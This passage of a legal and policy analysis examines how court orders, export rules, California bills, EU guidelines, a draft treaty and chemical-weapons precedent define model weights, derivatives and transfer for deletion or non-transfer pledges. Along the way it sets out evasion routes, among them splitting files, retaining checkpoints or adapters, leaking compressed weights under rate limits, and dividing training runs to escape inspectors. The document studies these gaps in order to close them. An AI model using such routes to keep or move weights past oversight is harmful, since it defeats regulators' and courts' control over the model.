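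In *Concord v. Anthropic*, music publishers asked for a preliminary injunction to stop Anthropic from training models on their lyrics while the case continued. Judge Eumi Lee refused in March 2025, mainly because the publishers had not shown harm that money could not repair. The scope of the request also counted against them. Their complaint listed 500 songs, but the injunction would have covered the rest of their catalogues too, perhaps hundreds of thousands of songs. Because the catalogues kept changing, Anthropic would have had no settled list to check its training data against.

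A deletion order for weights could have the same problem. An order to delete "all models related to" the example model would not make clear whether it covered reward models, merged models and adapters. A list of file hashes would be specific but would cover only exact copies. Under the rule against referring to other documents, a judge who wants to rely on the developer's inventory of files would usually need to include it in the order.

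In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order requiring a medical laboratory to overhaul its data security until it was reasonable. A court could not have enforced the order because it didn't identify any particular act to stop or perform. The FTC's definitions of affected work product are much more concrete, since they specify the data, the product and a deadline. They are vague only about files that might or might not be models.

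The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Armour* (1971) that the scope of a consent decree comes from its text, not from what one side hoped to achieve. Similarly, under Everalbum's agreement with the FTC, neither side may use an outside understanding to vary the order, though the FTC may use its complaint to interpret it. If Everalbum's lawyers had said in a meeting that "models" included optimizer states, the remark could not have added them to the order.

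Doubt about what an order covers generally favours the company when the government asks a judge to hold it in contempt. In *Taggart v. Lorenzen* (2019), the Supreme Court applied the traditional rule that courts should not hold a party in civil contempt where there is a "fair ground of doubt" about whether the order barred its conduct. A company that kept only the optimizer's moments could probably show such doubt. That would be harder for a company that kept the 32-bit master weights and called them an optimizer state, especially if its engineers had used them to restart the model.

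### Duties to keep what an order would destroy

A company may have a duty to keep a model that another duty requires it to delete. In the US, a party that reasonably expects a lawsuit must preserve relevant evidence. If it loses electronic files because it didn't take reasonable steps to preserve them, and the files can't be replaced, a judge may order measures to cure the harm. If it destroyed the files to deprive the other side of evidence, the judge may tell the jury to assume they would have hurt its case, or decide the case against it.

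Weights can be important evidence. Someone who claims that a model memorised their songs may want to test that model, because a later version could behave differently. A developer that promptly deleted everything to satisfy one regulator could therefore destroy evidence that a claimant needs, along with logs the developer might have used to clear itself.

A court order can override a promise to delete data. In May 2025 a judge in the New York Times case ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have erased, including ones that users had deleted. OpenAI objected that this conflicted with its promises to those users. Its duty to keep preserving new conversations ended that autumn. A judge could issue a similar order for model weights.

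The orders against Everalbum and Edmodo let each company put off destroying affected work product for as long as a government agency asked it to keep the material or the law required it to, including under rules on evidence in pending litigation. The company had to describe in its sworn statement what it was keeping and which duty applied. Once the duty ended, it had 30 days to destroy the material and swear that it had done so.

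This exception is well documented but can last a long time. If a related lawsuit runs for four years, a complete copy of the weights may survive that long under the company's control. Everalbum's order permits the company to keep and disclose the material but doesn't expressly forbid it to run a retained model in the meantime. Cambridge Analytica's order is stricter because it permanently bars the company from using or benefiting from the data or any information that originated from it.

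Cambridge Analytica's order also covers data held by someone else. If the UK's Information Commissioner's Office held any of the company's data, the ten days for deletion would start when the regulator returned it. Until then, the data would still exist outside the company's control.

Litigation can also create new copies, because the other side's experts may need access to a model to test it. The exception in Everalbum's order allows disclosure where the law requires it. Judges usually limit experts' access with protective orders, and an expert can often work on a machine that the developer controls. If the judge instead orders the developer to hand over the weights, doing so is a transfer, and a developer whose non-transfer pledge has no exception for court orders would have to break either the pledge or the order.

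## How export rules, bills and draft treaties define weights, derivatives and transfer

Export rules and AI bills have mostly defined models by the amount of computation used to train them. A court can define a model by the data its developer had no right to use, but a government worried about what a model can do has no such dataset to point to. Defining models by computation affects which leftover files a rule covers, sometimes in ways its drafters may not have intended.

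### The US entry for model weights

The US came close to a general non-transfer rule for advanced weights in January 2025, when the Bureau of Industry and Security published an export rule that added entry 4E091 to the control list. The entry covered the parameters of any AI model trained with 10^26 or more operations. The agency defined parameters as "any value learned during training" and gave weights and biases as examples. It would normally have refused licences to export these parameters to most countries and granted them for 18 close partners such as Japan and the UK.

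The phrase "any value" is helpful because shards, converted files and 32-bit master copies all contain values that the model learned, whatever engineers call them. The agency's preamble quotes a narrower definition from a 2023 executive order, which describes a weight as a numerical parameter that helps determine the model's outputs. Under that wording, a holder could argue that an extra output layer used only in training does not contain weights.

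The count of operations included pre-training and all later training, but not collecting and curating data. In its notes, the agency uses a one-layer model to derive the same 6 × N × D rule used here, so the example model, at 1.2 × 10^26 operations, would have been above the threshold.

Developers could not always keep a model under the threshold by training it on another model's outputs. If more than 10% of the training operations used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to count the operations that generated that data toward the new model's total. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer also had to count the operations used to train that model.

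Suppose a developer trains a new model with 100 billion parameters on 8 trillion tokens, which takes 4.8 × 10^24 operations. The example model generated 1 trillion of those tokens, or 12.5%, using another 2 × 10^24 operations. Adding the operations used to train the example model brings the total to about 1.27 × 10^26, so the entry covers the new model. If the example model had generated only 700 billion tokens, or 8.75%, the count would have stayed at 4.8 × 10^24. The entry could therefore cover a model that contained none of the example model's weights, and an examiner could not tell whether it did by comparing the two files.

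### The example's leftover files under the entry

Training to the example's 80% checkpoint took 9.6 × 10^25 operations, which is below the 10^26 threshold. On the most natural reading, the developer could have sent that checkpoint abroad without a licence under 4E091. The agency might have argued that the file holds early parameters of a model that later passed the threshold, but no such model existed when the program saved the checkpoint, and nothing in the entry changes a file's status afterwards. The notes mention checkpoints only to explain that several versions of a data-generating model count as one.

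The example run passes 10^26 operations 83.3% of the way through training. A foreign recipient with a checkpoint from just before that point, the remaining data and 10,000 similar chips could finish the model in about two months. If averaging a few such checkpoints worked as well as in ByteDance's tests, the recipient might need much less training, or none. The rule could also have covered the finished model as a foreign product if the recipient had trained it on listed advanced chips, but only once the recipient already had the model.

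The optimizer state would have been easier to classify than under the FTC's definitions. The entry covered the master copy of the weights, which consists of learned values. Its coverage of the two moments is doubtful, because they are running averages of gradients and the agency treated "parameters" as another name for weights.

An adapter for the example model also holds learned values, though its own training may have taken only a tiny fraction of 10^26 operations. The better reading is that the entry covered it, because an adapter supplies some of the parameters of a larger model whose operation count includes pre-training. An exporter could argue that the adapter is a separate item with its own, much lower count. A delta is even harder to classify, because a program computes it by subtraction after training ends.

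Under a separate note, a covered foreign-made model remained covered after fine-tuning, quantization (rounding the weights) or other post-training changes. The note's wording appears in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, an unofficial copy of the rule in a database of AI policy documents. According to the preamble, the model remained covered even if the further training used unlisted chips. Otherwise, a company could have trained a model on controlled chips and then removed it from US jurisdiction by quantizing it on unlisted ones.

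The agency mentioned quantization only in the note on foreign models, and the main entry had no matching note for models made in the US. A 4-bit copy of the example would almost certainly still have been covered, but an exporter could have pointed to that omission and to the fact that the copy's numbers came from rounding rather than learning.

### When a model falls outside the control

The entry excluded published weights. It also excluded models derived from them, unless the additional training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of a moving benchmark, whichever was higher. The preamble gives the first figure as 2 × 10^25, so a model with 2.2 × 10^25 operations of additional training would have been covered according to the preamble but excluded under the entry. The entry is the operative text, but a similar mismatch in a treaty could start a dispute.

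The allowance would have left some valuable files uncontrolled. The developer in the earlier example, which used 1.2 × 10^25 operations to train a public base model with reinforcement learning, could have sent the resulting adapter to anyone under this entry.

The moving benchmark also determined which closed models the entry covered, because those trained with fewer operations were exempt. The benchmark was the number of operations that the most efficient published methods would need to train a model as capable as the best published one. The agency reasoned that nobody would divert a closed model if a better one was freely available.

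If somebody had published a model whose performance took 2 × 10^26 operations to match, the example, at 1.2 × 10^26, would have dropped out of the control although its weights had not changed. The allowance for derivatives of published models would have risen to 5 × 10^25. The benchmark could not fall as training methods improved. A third party's decision to publish could therefore have released someone from a promise not to transfer the example under this definition. That may be reasonable for a pledge about dangerous abilities, since the abilities would already be public, but it makes less sense for a pledge that protects a developer's property.

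### Repeal, and the trouble with 10^26

Exporters never had to comply with 4E091, because the agency announced that it was rescinding the rule two days before compliance was due to start on 15 May 2025. The rule's text was still in the federal code in mid-2026, but the agency was not enforcing it, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), a law firm's alert.

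The US formally repealed 4E091 on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) lists it among the provisions that a new rule removed. The US export list therefore no longer has an entry for model weights, and the new rule controls access to chips instead.

By then the threshold was out of date. The agency had expected models trained with 10^26 operations to be the next generation, and to make dangerous activities much easier. But most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer operations, including, according to Kaplan, some that advanced the frontier. The entry would therefore have covered few of the new models from one of the leading developers. Kaplan added that public estimates of the models' training computation had typically been too high, so an outsider relying on them could have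 wrongly concluded that a model was covered.

Better methods partly explain this. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, an ability that took 10^26 operations in January 2025 would take about 1.1 × 10^25 two years later. A regulator could lower the threshold each year to keep up, but the rule would then cover more and more models, many of them already published.

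A pledge about a single model can avoid this problem by naming the model. A general rule needs a threshold because its drafters can't list models that don't exist yet. But the pledge has the same problem if it uses computation to decide which checkpoints or derivatives it covers, as the 80% checkpoint shows.

### Derivatives in California's bills

California's legislature passed a bill in 2024, SB 1047, that defined derivatives in a way closer to what a pledge needs. It would have required developers to be able to shut down a covered model and the derivatives under their control. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, partly because he thought smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the large ones it targeted.

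The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. The example qualifies on both counts, since its training costs $168 million at the assumed $2 per chip-hour. A "covered model derivative" could be any of four things:

- an unmodified copy;
- a copy with post-training modifications unrelated to fine-tuning;
- a copy fine-tuned with at most 3 × 10^25 operations, "the cost of which" exceeds $10 million;
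- a copy combined with other software.

The second item would cover a quantized or pruned version well, and it sets no minimum precision that a holder could go below to avoid it. The third item is the problem because, read literally, it counts a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. On the example's assumptions, $10 million buys 7.2 × 10^24 operations. A copy fine-tuned for $300, as with Vicuna, would be neither an unmodified copy nor a derivative under the third item, and the second item expressly excludes fine-tuning.

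A court could have avoided this result by reading "the cost of which" as referring to the upper limit of 3 × 10^25 operations. The item would then have covered any fine-tuning up to that limit, provided that 3 × 10^25 operations would cost more than $10 million. This reading would also have fit the rest of the bill better. A copy fine-tuned with more than 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, became a covered model in its own right, so a copy with less fine-tuning should logically have remained a derivative. A court might also have treated a fine-tuned copy as one "combined with other software", though that stretches the phrase.

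The table gives the most natural readings for the example's files. The first column treats the model as unpublished and made in the US.

| File | 4E091 | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| Backup of the finished weights | Covered | Covered |
| Checkpoint at 80% | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |
| 32-bit master copy | Covered | Probably covered |
| The optimizer's two moments alone | Doubtful | Not covered |
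| 4-bit version | Almost certainly covered | Covered |
| Full variant fine-tuned for $300 | Covered | Arguable |
| Adapter without the base | Probably covered | Doubtful |
| Delta without the base | Arguable | Doubtful |

SB 1047 covered adapters and deltas less well because it required every kind of derivative to be a "copy" of the covered model, and neither file is a copy until someone combines it with the base model.

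California's later law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. Large developers must publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised "modification or transfer", but the law defines neither word. The omission matters less in a duty to describe security measures than in a promise not to transfer a model.

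### When a modified model becomes someone else's

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models, so regulators have to decide when a company that modifies a model becomes a provider itself. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set the cutoff at one third of the computation used to train the original model, which is 4 × 10^25 operations for the example model. If the modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the cutoff is instead a third of a fixed threshold. For the most capable class of models, which the Act presumes to start at 10^25 operations, that is about 3.3 × 10^24. A company modifying the example model without a known or estimated figure would therefore reach the cutoff with one twelfth as much computation as a company that knew it.

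The one-third test applies only when a different company makes the change. The guidelines treat everything the original provider does to a model after the large pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. Under the guidelines, spending 6 × 10^25 operations on further training would therefore create a new model if a customer did it, but not if the example's developer did.

The next table compares the thresholds for a model the size of the one in the example. It also includes a guideline from the January 2025 rule that limited operators of approved data centres to fine-tuning a covered model with at most 25% of its original training compute. The numbers of days assume the same 10,000 chips.

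| Rule | Line for further training | Days | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4E091, if the starting model is public | at least 2.5 × 10^25 | 72 or more | The export control starts to apply |
| US data-centre guideline | 3 × 10^25 | 87 | The operator needs permission |
| SB 1047 | 3 × 10^25 | 87 | The result is a covered model in its own right |
| EU guidelines | 4 × 10^25 | 116 | The modifier takes on a provider's duties |

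In all four, more training brings more regulation or gives someone additional duties. If a deletion pledge used one of these numbers to define when a derivative becomes a new model, more training would instead end the duty to delete it. A holder could train the covered model for another 116 days, call the result new and keep it, probably with its old abilities intact. The EU threshold works for its own purpose because somebody remains responsible for the model on either side of it.

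### A draft treaty built around training runs

Scher and colleagues at MIRI have drafted an agreement that is mainly about stopping new training. Its members, led by the US and China, would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. Any further training of a model that existed when the agreement took effect would count as post-training and be limited to 10^23 operations.

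The definitions article has 20 entries but does not define a copy or a derivative. It mentions parameters only in defining a training run, which is any process that optimises them by "gradient-based or other search/learning methods". The draft lets people go on using existing AI, so it has less need to list files than a deletion pledge would. Under its definition, averaging checkpoints isn't obviously a training run, and neither is plain rounding to 4 bits. The more elaborate quantization methods probably are, because they adjust the weights to match the original's outputs.

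The limit of 10^23 operations in effect caps the computation a holder may use to restore a model. It equals 0.083% of the example's training, so a holder who had lost the finished model could lawfully complete training only from a checkpoint saved in the last 0.083% of the run. Finishing the 99% checkpoint would take 12 times the limit, and finishing the 80% checkpoint would take 240 times. The limit does not stop someone from merging an adapter, undoing a random split or restoring a backup, because those steps involve no training.

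A holder might try to divide the work into several runs, each just under 10^23. The articles on definitions and training don't specify whether successive runs on one model are counted together. But any run above 10^22 would need written approval from US and Chinese inspectors at the site, who would presumably notice a dozen requests to continue training the same checkpoint. Avoiding approval by keeping each run below 10^22 would take 120 runs for the 99% checkpoint.

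The draft also allows its thresholds to be updated as they go out of date. The head of its technical body could change a threshold immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the governing council approved it. The US and China would each have a veto on that council. For low-precision arithmetic, the draft counts the total operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a developer couldn't lower the count by changing number formats.

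Monitoring could create more copies of the weights. A country would have to give the technical body checkpoints on request, including the final model, for training runs above 10^22 operations. Inspectors could not take storage devices or data from the training site, but the body might still end up with weights from many countries. A country that had also signed a strict non-transfer pledge would need an exception to hand over these checkpoints, and a later deletion pledge would have to cover the technical body's copies.

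### What counts as sending a model

US export law gives "transfer" several meanings. Sending an item out of the country is an export. Giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the US can also count as an export, called a deemed export. A change of user or use within a foreign country is an in-country transfer. The January 2025 rule required a licence for all of these, but exempted deemed exports to employees of companies based in the US or the 18 partners. Without that exemption, a laboratory in California might have needed a licence to let a foreign engineer work with its own model.

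Under general US export rules, sending or storing unclassified technology abroad is not an export if it stays encrypted from end to end to an approved standard, no third party has the means to decrypt it, and the sender doesn't intentionally store it in Russia or a country under a US arms embargo. But the rules also control "access information", such as passwords and decryption keys. Someone who knows that handing over a key would release controlled technology needs the same permission to hand it over as to send the technology itself.

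The developer in the example could put an encrypted 2-terabyte copy on a server in Brazil without this counting as an export, but would then need a licence to send the 32-byte key. The same reasoning fits a random split, where each file serves as the key to the other, although a split might not meet the required standard. A recipient without the key can't run the model, so it is sensible not to count sending the encrypted file as a transfer. The same exception would be a poor fit for a definition of deletion, because the developer still has both the file and the key.

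The January 2025 rule placed no new limits on remote access through an API, which lets a customer's software send questions to the model and receive answers while the weights stay where they are. According to AGORA's copy of the rule, operators of approved data centres could also offer such access, as long as the US government had not restricted it for computers in the US. They also had to limit how fast data could leave through each interface. Any interface fast enough to leak the weights within six months had to be a narrow, carefully reviewed API.

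Transferring the example's 2 terabytes over six months requires a rate of about 127 kilobytes per second. At that rate, an insider who first compressed the model to 4 bits could get it out in about six weeks. If the covered model was a variant of a public base, a 7.8-gigabyte adapter would take 17 hours. A limit based on the size of the original weights would therefore be far too loose for some of the files that can restore the model.

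Since the November repeal, US rules have looked at remote access from the other end. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres if the exporter knows that they will provide large amounts of computing, directly or indirectly, to companies based in Macau or countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The agency's announcement, Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), presents this as bringing remote use closer to the existing controls on shipping chips. (Under an executive order, both documents call AI "super intelligence". In Scher and colleagues' draft, superintelligence means an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, so treaty negotiators could not assume that the word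 meant the same to everyone.)

Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12 million units of processing performance, or about 760 Nvidia H100 chips, in one data centre or several linked ones. If each chip sustained 4 × 10^14 operations per second, a customer just under the threshold could finish training the example's 99% checkpoint in 46 days but would need about two and a half years for the 80% checkpoint. Chip controls can therefore support a non-transfer pledge by slowing restoration, but they do little once a file with an R near zero has left.

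The new rule also covers changes in access after delivery. If a data centre imports chips for a permitted use and later starts serving a restricted customer above the threshold, it needs a licence at that point. Similarly, a restricted company could buy a partner that had lawfully received a model, and so get the weights without any file crossing a border. A non-transfer pledge that applied only when a file moved would not cover that purchase.

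US export rules generally don't apply to published technology, which anyone can obtain and pass on without restriction. Under 4E091, the developer in the example would have needed a licence to send its weights to one company in Brazil, but could have posted them on a public website without one. The agency had decided that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being, and knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A non-transfer pledge that copied the exemption for published technology would let the holder avoid the pledge by publishing the model.

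The main entry excluded parameters that had been "published", without specifying that publication had to be intentional. AGORA's copy refers to "intentional publication" only in the guidelines for approved data centres. If a thief had posted the example's weights online, as the customer's employee did with miqu, exporters might have argued that the entry no longer covered those weights. A pledge could still bind the holder after a leak, but by then it would protect very little.

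### Direct and indirect transfer

The wording in arms-control treaties is broader. The protocol on blinding laser weapons, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent, forbids transfers to "any State or non-State entity". Article I of the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty goes further by forbidding the nuclear powers to transfer nuclear weapons "or control over such weapons" to anyone, "directly, or indirectly".

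For weights, the word "control" would add more than "indirectly". A developer that sends a partner the key to an encrypted copy gives the partner control of the model, even if the partner has had the file for months. An owner that sells a company along with its servers also gives the buyer control. An ordinary API customer probably doesn't control the model, because it receives answers but cannot copy the weights, retrain them or stop the developer from switching the model off.

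Control can also be hard to establish. The US has long kept nuclear weapons in allied countries in Europe and maintains that this is not a transfer, because American forces keep custody of them in peacetime. Other states have objected, partly because allied pilots train to deliver the weapons in a war. A developer might similarly install a model in a sealed module at a partner's data centre and keep the only key. Whether that was a transfer could depend on who would have the key in an emergency.

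The word "indirectly" most clearly covers transfers through an intermediary, such as a subsidiary or a cloud company. It might also cover the earlier case in which a developer gives a partner the base model in January and a file of changes in April, but a lawyer could object that neither file was the improved model.

A second duty in the same article of the nuclear treaty fits this case better. The nuclear powers must not "in any way" assist a state without nuclear weapons to make or acquire them. Similar wording for a covered model would apply to the file of changes, the 80% checkpoint and the training data needed to finish it. It might also apply to a published paper on training methods or a shipment of ordinary chips. The treaty's members had a similar problem with its rules on exporting equipment "especially designed or prepared" for handling nuclear material. A group of supplier countries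 spent several years agreeing on a list of what that phrase covered and published it in 1974.

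## Writing a clause that leaves no usable remainder

The nuclear suppliers made a vague phrase workable by writing a list. A drafter of a pledge about model weights can do the same, or define the covered files by their origin, by what they can do, or by how little it would take to restore the model from them. Each method misclassifies different files, so combining methods can work better than using any one alone.

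### Four ways to define the covered files

A clause can list the types of file it covers, such as "all copies, backups, checkpoints, optimizer states, quantized and pruned versions, fine-tuned variants, adapters and deltas of the model". (This and the other sample wordings are illustrations and come from no existing instrument.) Engineers can start work on such a list the day they receive it, without running any experiments, and a judge can see whether they finished. That certainty matters a lot when a company can escape contempt by showing a fair ground of doubt. But the list covers only what its drafters thought of. A reward model built from the covered model isn't obviously on it, and neither is one half of a random split. The list also covers harmless files. A checkpoint from 1% of the way through the example run has an R of 0.99, so keeping it would save three and a half days out of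 350.

A clause can instead define the covered files by derivation, as "all weights, or changes to weights, computed in whole or in part from the model's weights". A holder can't get a file out of this definition by rounding, pruning, merging or retraining it, because there is no threshold to stay below. The holder usually knows which files it built from which, and an examiner can often check. However, the definition misses files that the finished weights were themselves computed from, such as the 80% checkpoint and the base model. A drafter can add these ancestors, but if the covered model is a variant of a public one, the clause then covers the public base too. The words "weights, or changes to weights" keep the clause from covering every answer the chatbot ever wrote, since those were also computed from the weights.

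A clause based on ability might cover "any system that scores at least 90% as well as the model on every test in the annex". This comes closest to what two rival states worry about. It excludes copies too damaged to work, and nobody has to decide which file types count. But inspectors would be doing an unfamiliar job. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that an inspector looking for sarin checks whether a substance is present, whereas an AI inspector has to judge whether a capability is dangerous. A holder could also evade the clause by pruning the model until it fails one test, then repairing it later. And the clause would cover a rival company's independently developed model if it performed as well.

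The last method uses restoration cost. A clause might cover "any file, or set of files the holder can bring together, from which the model's abilities could be restored with less than 10% of the computation used to train it". It handles combinations well and leaves out the optimizer's moments and very early checkpoints. The percentage need not be arbitrary either, because a drafter can work it out from what inspectors would notice:

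R* = (H × g^t) / C

Here C is the computation that trained the covered model, H is the computation in the largest training run that could escape notice, g is the yearly gain in efficiency and t is the number of years the pledge should hold. If H is 10^23 operations, the limit on further training in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, and g is the threefold gain they cite, then R* for the example model is 0.00083 today and 0.2 after five years. A threshold of 10% would therefore be safe for a little over four years. After about six and a half years R* reaches 1, so a hidden run could train an equally good model from scratch, and no definition of leftover files would help. This assumes that better methods reduce the computation needed for restoration at the same rate as for training from scratch, which nobody has tested.

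This method's weakness is that someone has to estimate R. For the 80% checkpoint, R is 0.2 if the holder must finish the run, but close to zero if averaging checkpoints can replace the rest of it. The holder will argue for 0.2. The wording also covers files it was not meant to cover. Anyone could recreate Vicuna from LLaMA with about 0.14% of the training that LLaMA took, so a promise to delete Vicuna would oblige its makers to delete LLaMA too.

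The table applies the four sample wordings to files from the example, treating the finished model as the covered one.

| File | List | Derivation | Ability | Restoration cost below 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup of the finished weights | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Checkpoint at 80% | Covered | Not covered | Probably not | Only if averaging can replace the rest of the run |
| Checkpoint at 1% | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
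| 32-bit master copy | Covered | Arguable | Covered | Covered |
| The optimizer's two moments alone | Covered | Arguable | Not covered | Not covered |
| 4-bit version | Covered | Covered | Probably covered | Covered |
| Half-sized pruned version that fails one test | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Unknown |
| Reward model built from the model | Arguable | Covered | Not covered | Probably covered |
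| Adapter without the model | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Only with a merged copy |
| One half of a random split | Arguable | Arguable | Not covered | Only if the holder can reach the other half |
| Independent model of equal ability | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Covered, as worded |

It is arguable whether the master copy counts as derived from the covered model. The program made the finished 16-bit weights by rounding the master copy, so strictly the covered model derives from the master copy.

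A definition based on what a file can do is the weakest to use alone, because it misses nearly every file that needs one more step before it works. The best starting point is a definition based on derivation, if the drafter extends it to the files the model was derived from. Because that covers too much, the pledge can exempt files that turn out to be harmless, judged by how hard it would be to restore the model from them. A list is still useful as a set of examples. Arms control already uses this combination of a wide definition, illustrative lists and limited exemptions.

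### What the chemical weapons treaty offers

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. Article II, as published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which carries out the treaty, defines chemical weapons to include all toxic chemicals and their precursors, "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The exception applies only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research and protection against chemical weapons.

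The treaty also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, which set out what inspectors check. They don't limit the ban, and Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, shows why that was wise. The schedules stayed the same from 1997 until June 2020, despite published accusations that Soviet scientists had investigated a more toxic group of nerve agents, the novichoks. Member states took up the matter only after someone poisoned a former Russian spy and his daughter with a novichok in England in 2018. In August 2020, about two months after the longer list took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with another novichok. The treaty's general definition covered this one, even though it only shared features with two of the new entries and matched neither.

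Purpose is a weaker test for weights than for chemicals. A hundred tonnes of a nerve agent is far more than any laboratory needs, so the quantity is evidence of intent. A safety researcher and a cheat each need only one copy of a model, so quantity doesn't help tell them apart. Kelle asks how officials can know what someone intends to do even with a chemical. A pledge about weights can borrow the chemical weapons treaty's structure, in which everything is covered unless an exception applies, but someone other than the holder should decide whether the purpose is genuine.

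The most useful words in Article II may be "together or separately", which it applies to the items it defines as chemical weapons. These include munitions designed to release toxic chemicals and equipment designed for use with those munitions. The OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* explains that each component counts as a chemical weapon, whether or not anyone has assembled it. Even an empty shell designed for sarin is therefore a chemical weapon.

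A developer that keeps a base model while its partner keeps the delta is much like a state that stores shells in one depot and sarin in another. If the pledge used the treaty's phrase, neither the developer nor its partner could defend itself by saying that its file doesn't work alone. The phrase also covers a random split of the weights, and an encrypted copy and its key.

If the clause went too far, it would cover any file that someone could combine with another, including a public base model that works with thousands of harmless adapters. The Convention faces a similar problem with binary weapons, in which two chemicals react to form the toxic agent. It exempts precursors meant for ordinary industrial use and singles out the "key component", the precursor that "plays the most important role in determining the toxic properties" of the product. When the covered model is a variant of a public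 base, the delta is the key component and the base resembles an industrial chemical. When the covered model is a private base, the base itself is the key component, and an adapter matters mainly because someone could use it to recover that base.

The Convention is a less encouraging precedent for exempting damaged copies. It has a separate category for weapons made from 1925 to 1946 that have decayed too much to work. According to the OPCW, its members have not yet agreed on how to judge whether a weapon has decayed that far. A pledge that exempted pruned or 2-bit copies as "too damaged to use" would raise the same question, which would be harder to answer for models because further training can repair them.

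### An annex that experts can amend

Thresholds, tests and lists of file types will go out of date sooner than the rest of a pledge, so they belong in an annex with its own amendment procedure. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article XV* sets out how the chemical treaty does this. Amending the treaty takes a majority of all members, no votes against, and ratification by every state that voted in favour. Changing the list of chemicals is easier. The OPCW's director-general assesses the proposal, its council makes a recommendation within 90 days, and the change passes if no member objects within another 90 days. If a member objects, the full conference decides.

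A change normally takes effect 180 days after the director-general announces it. For the novichoks, the OPCW (2019) gave notice on 10 December 2019 and the new entries applied from 7 June 2020, 27 months after the attack on the former spy. Even if no one objects, the steps can take about a year, long enough for the example's 10,000 chips to train the whole model again. Andersson Sundén and colleagues think the chemical treaty's procedures have lasted because the weapons have hardly changed, whereas AI abilities change every six to 24 months. A pledge about weights would need shorter deadlines or a power to make temporary changes, like the one in Scher and colleagues' draft.

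The main text should still contain the definition, so that a deadlock among the experts doesn't create a gap. It should also state which annexes the experts may change. Raising the threshold from 10% to 20% could decide whether a developer has to destroy a valuable checkpoint, even though the change looks technical. The chemical treaty avoids arguments over whether a change to its schedules is technical by letting all such changes go through the easier procedure. In a court case, the judge would have to approve changes, since an injunction must itself describe what it requires.

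### An inventory, and a presumption about what it omits

Both sides need a list of what exists before anything is destroyed. The OPCW's *Article III* gives each new member of the Chemical Weapons Convention 30 days to declare the location and quantity of its chemical weapons, with a detailed inventory. The state must also report other countries' chemical weapons on its territory and any it has sent or received, directly or indirectly, since 1946. The OPCW's rules for declarations include unfilled munitions in the inventory.

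The equivalent declaration for a model would list each file's type, size, hash and location, who controls the disk, who holds any key, and everyone who has received a copy. It should also explain how the files relate to each other, because an adapter looks unimportant to a reader who doesn't know that a merged copy exists elsewhere. The chemical treaty lets members leave out weapons that they buried before 1977 or dumped at sea before 1985. A developer might ask to leave out old backups too, but restoring a backup is much easier than recovering a shell from the seabed.

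Syria shows how incomplete an inventory can be. It joined the treaty in 2013 and declared 26 locations. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) confirms that all 27 declared production facilities and all the declared chemicals shipped abroad in 2014 were destroyed, but it also reports that more than 100 other locations may have been involved in the programme. In May 2026, a year and a half after a change of government, inspectors working with the new authorities found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. In Arms Control Today's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*, the country's ambassador to the OPCW doubts that a "100-percent accurate declaration" will ever be possible.

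A 7.8-gigabyte adapter is easier to move than an aerial bomb, so a pledge should settle in advance what happens when an undeclared file turns up. Under a presumption of coverage, a file that tests link to the covered model counts as covered unless the holder proves otherwise, and the holder can't rely on any exception for it. The holder then gains nothing by leaving a borderline file off the list and arguing about it later.

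It also reduces the need for a formal accusation, which states avoid. By November 2021, 55 members of the chemical weapons treaty had asked Russia to explain the Navalny poisoning. Kelle notes that they went no further, although the treaty allows them to demand an inspection. Andersson Sundén and colleagues find that states tend not to make such demands when the suspect has a powerful patron.

The presumption should apply only after a test or a document has connected a file to the covered model. A data centre may store petabytes of customers' encrypted files, and presuming that each one hides a model would be unworkable. Honest holders also lose track of copies, as RAND's warnings about forgotten backups suggest. A holder that reports a stray file soon after finding it should have to delete it but face no penalty. That would encourage staff to report such files, and Scher and Thiergart rate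 interviews and whistleblower programmes as likely to be effective for checking many kinds of claim.

### Exceptions

Inspectors and courts have the strongest claim to keep something, inspectors as a reference for later tests and courts as evidence. But a complete copy in a court's storage has the same R as one in the developer's. Inspectors can usually manage with hashes and the embedding table. If a lawsuit needs the whole model, the exception should name the custodian and expire when the case ends. A non-transfer pledge should then permit delivery only to that custodian.

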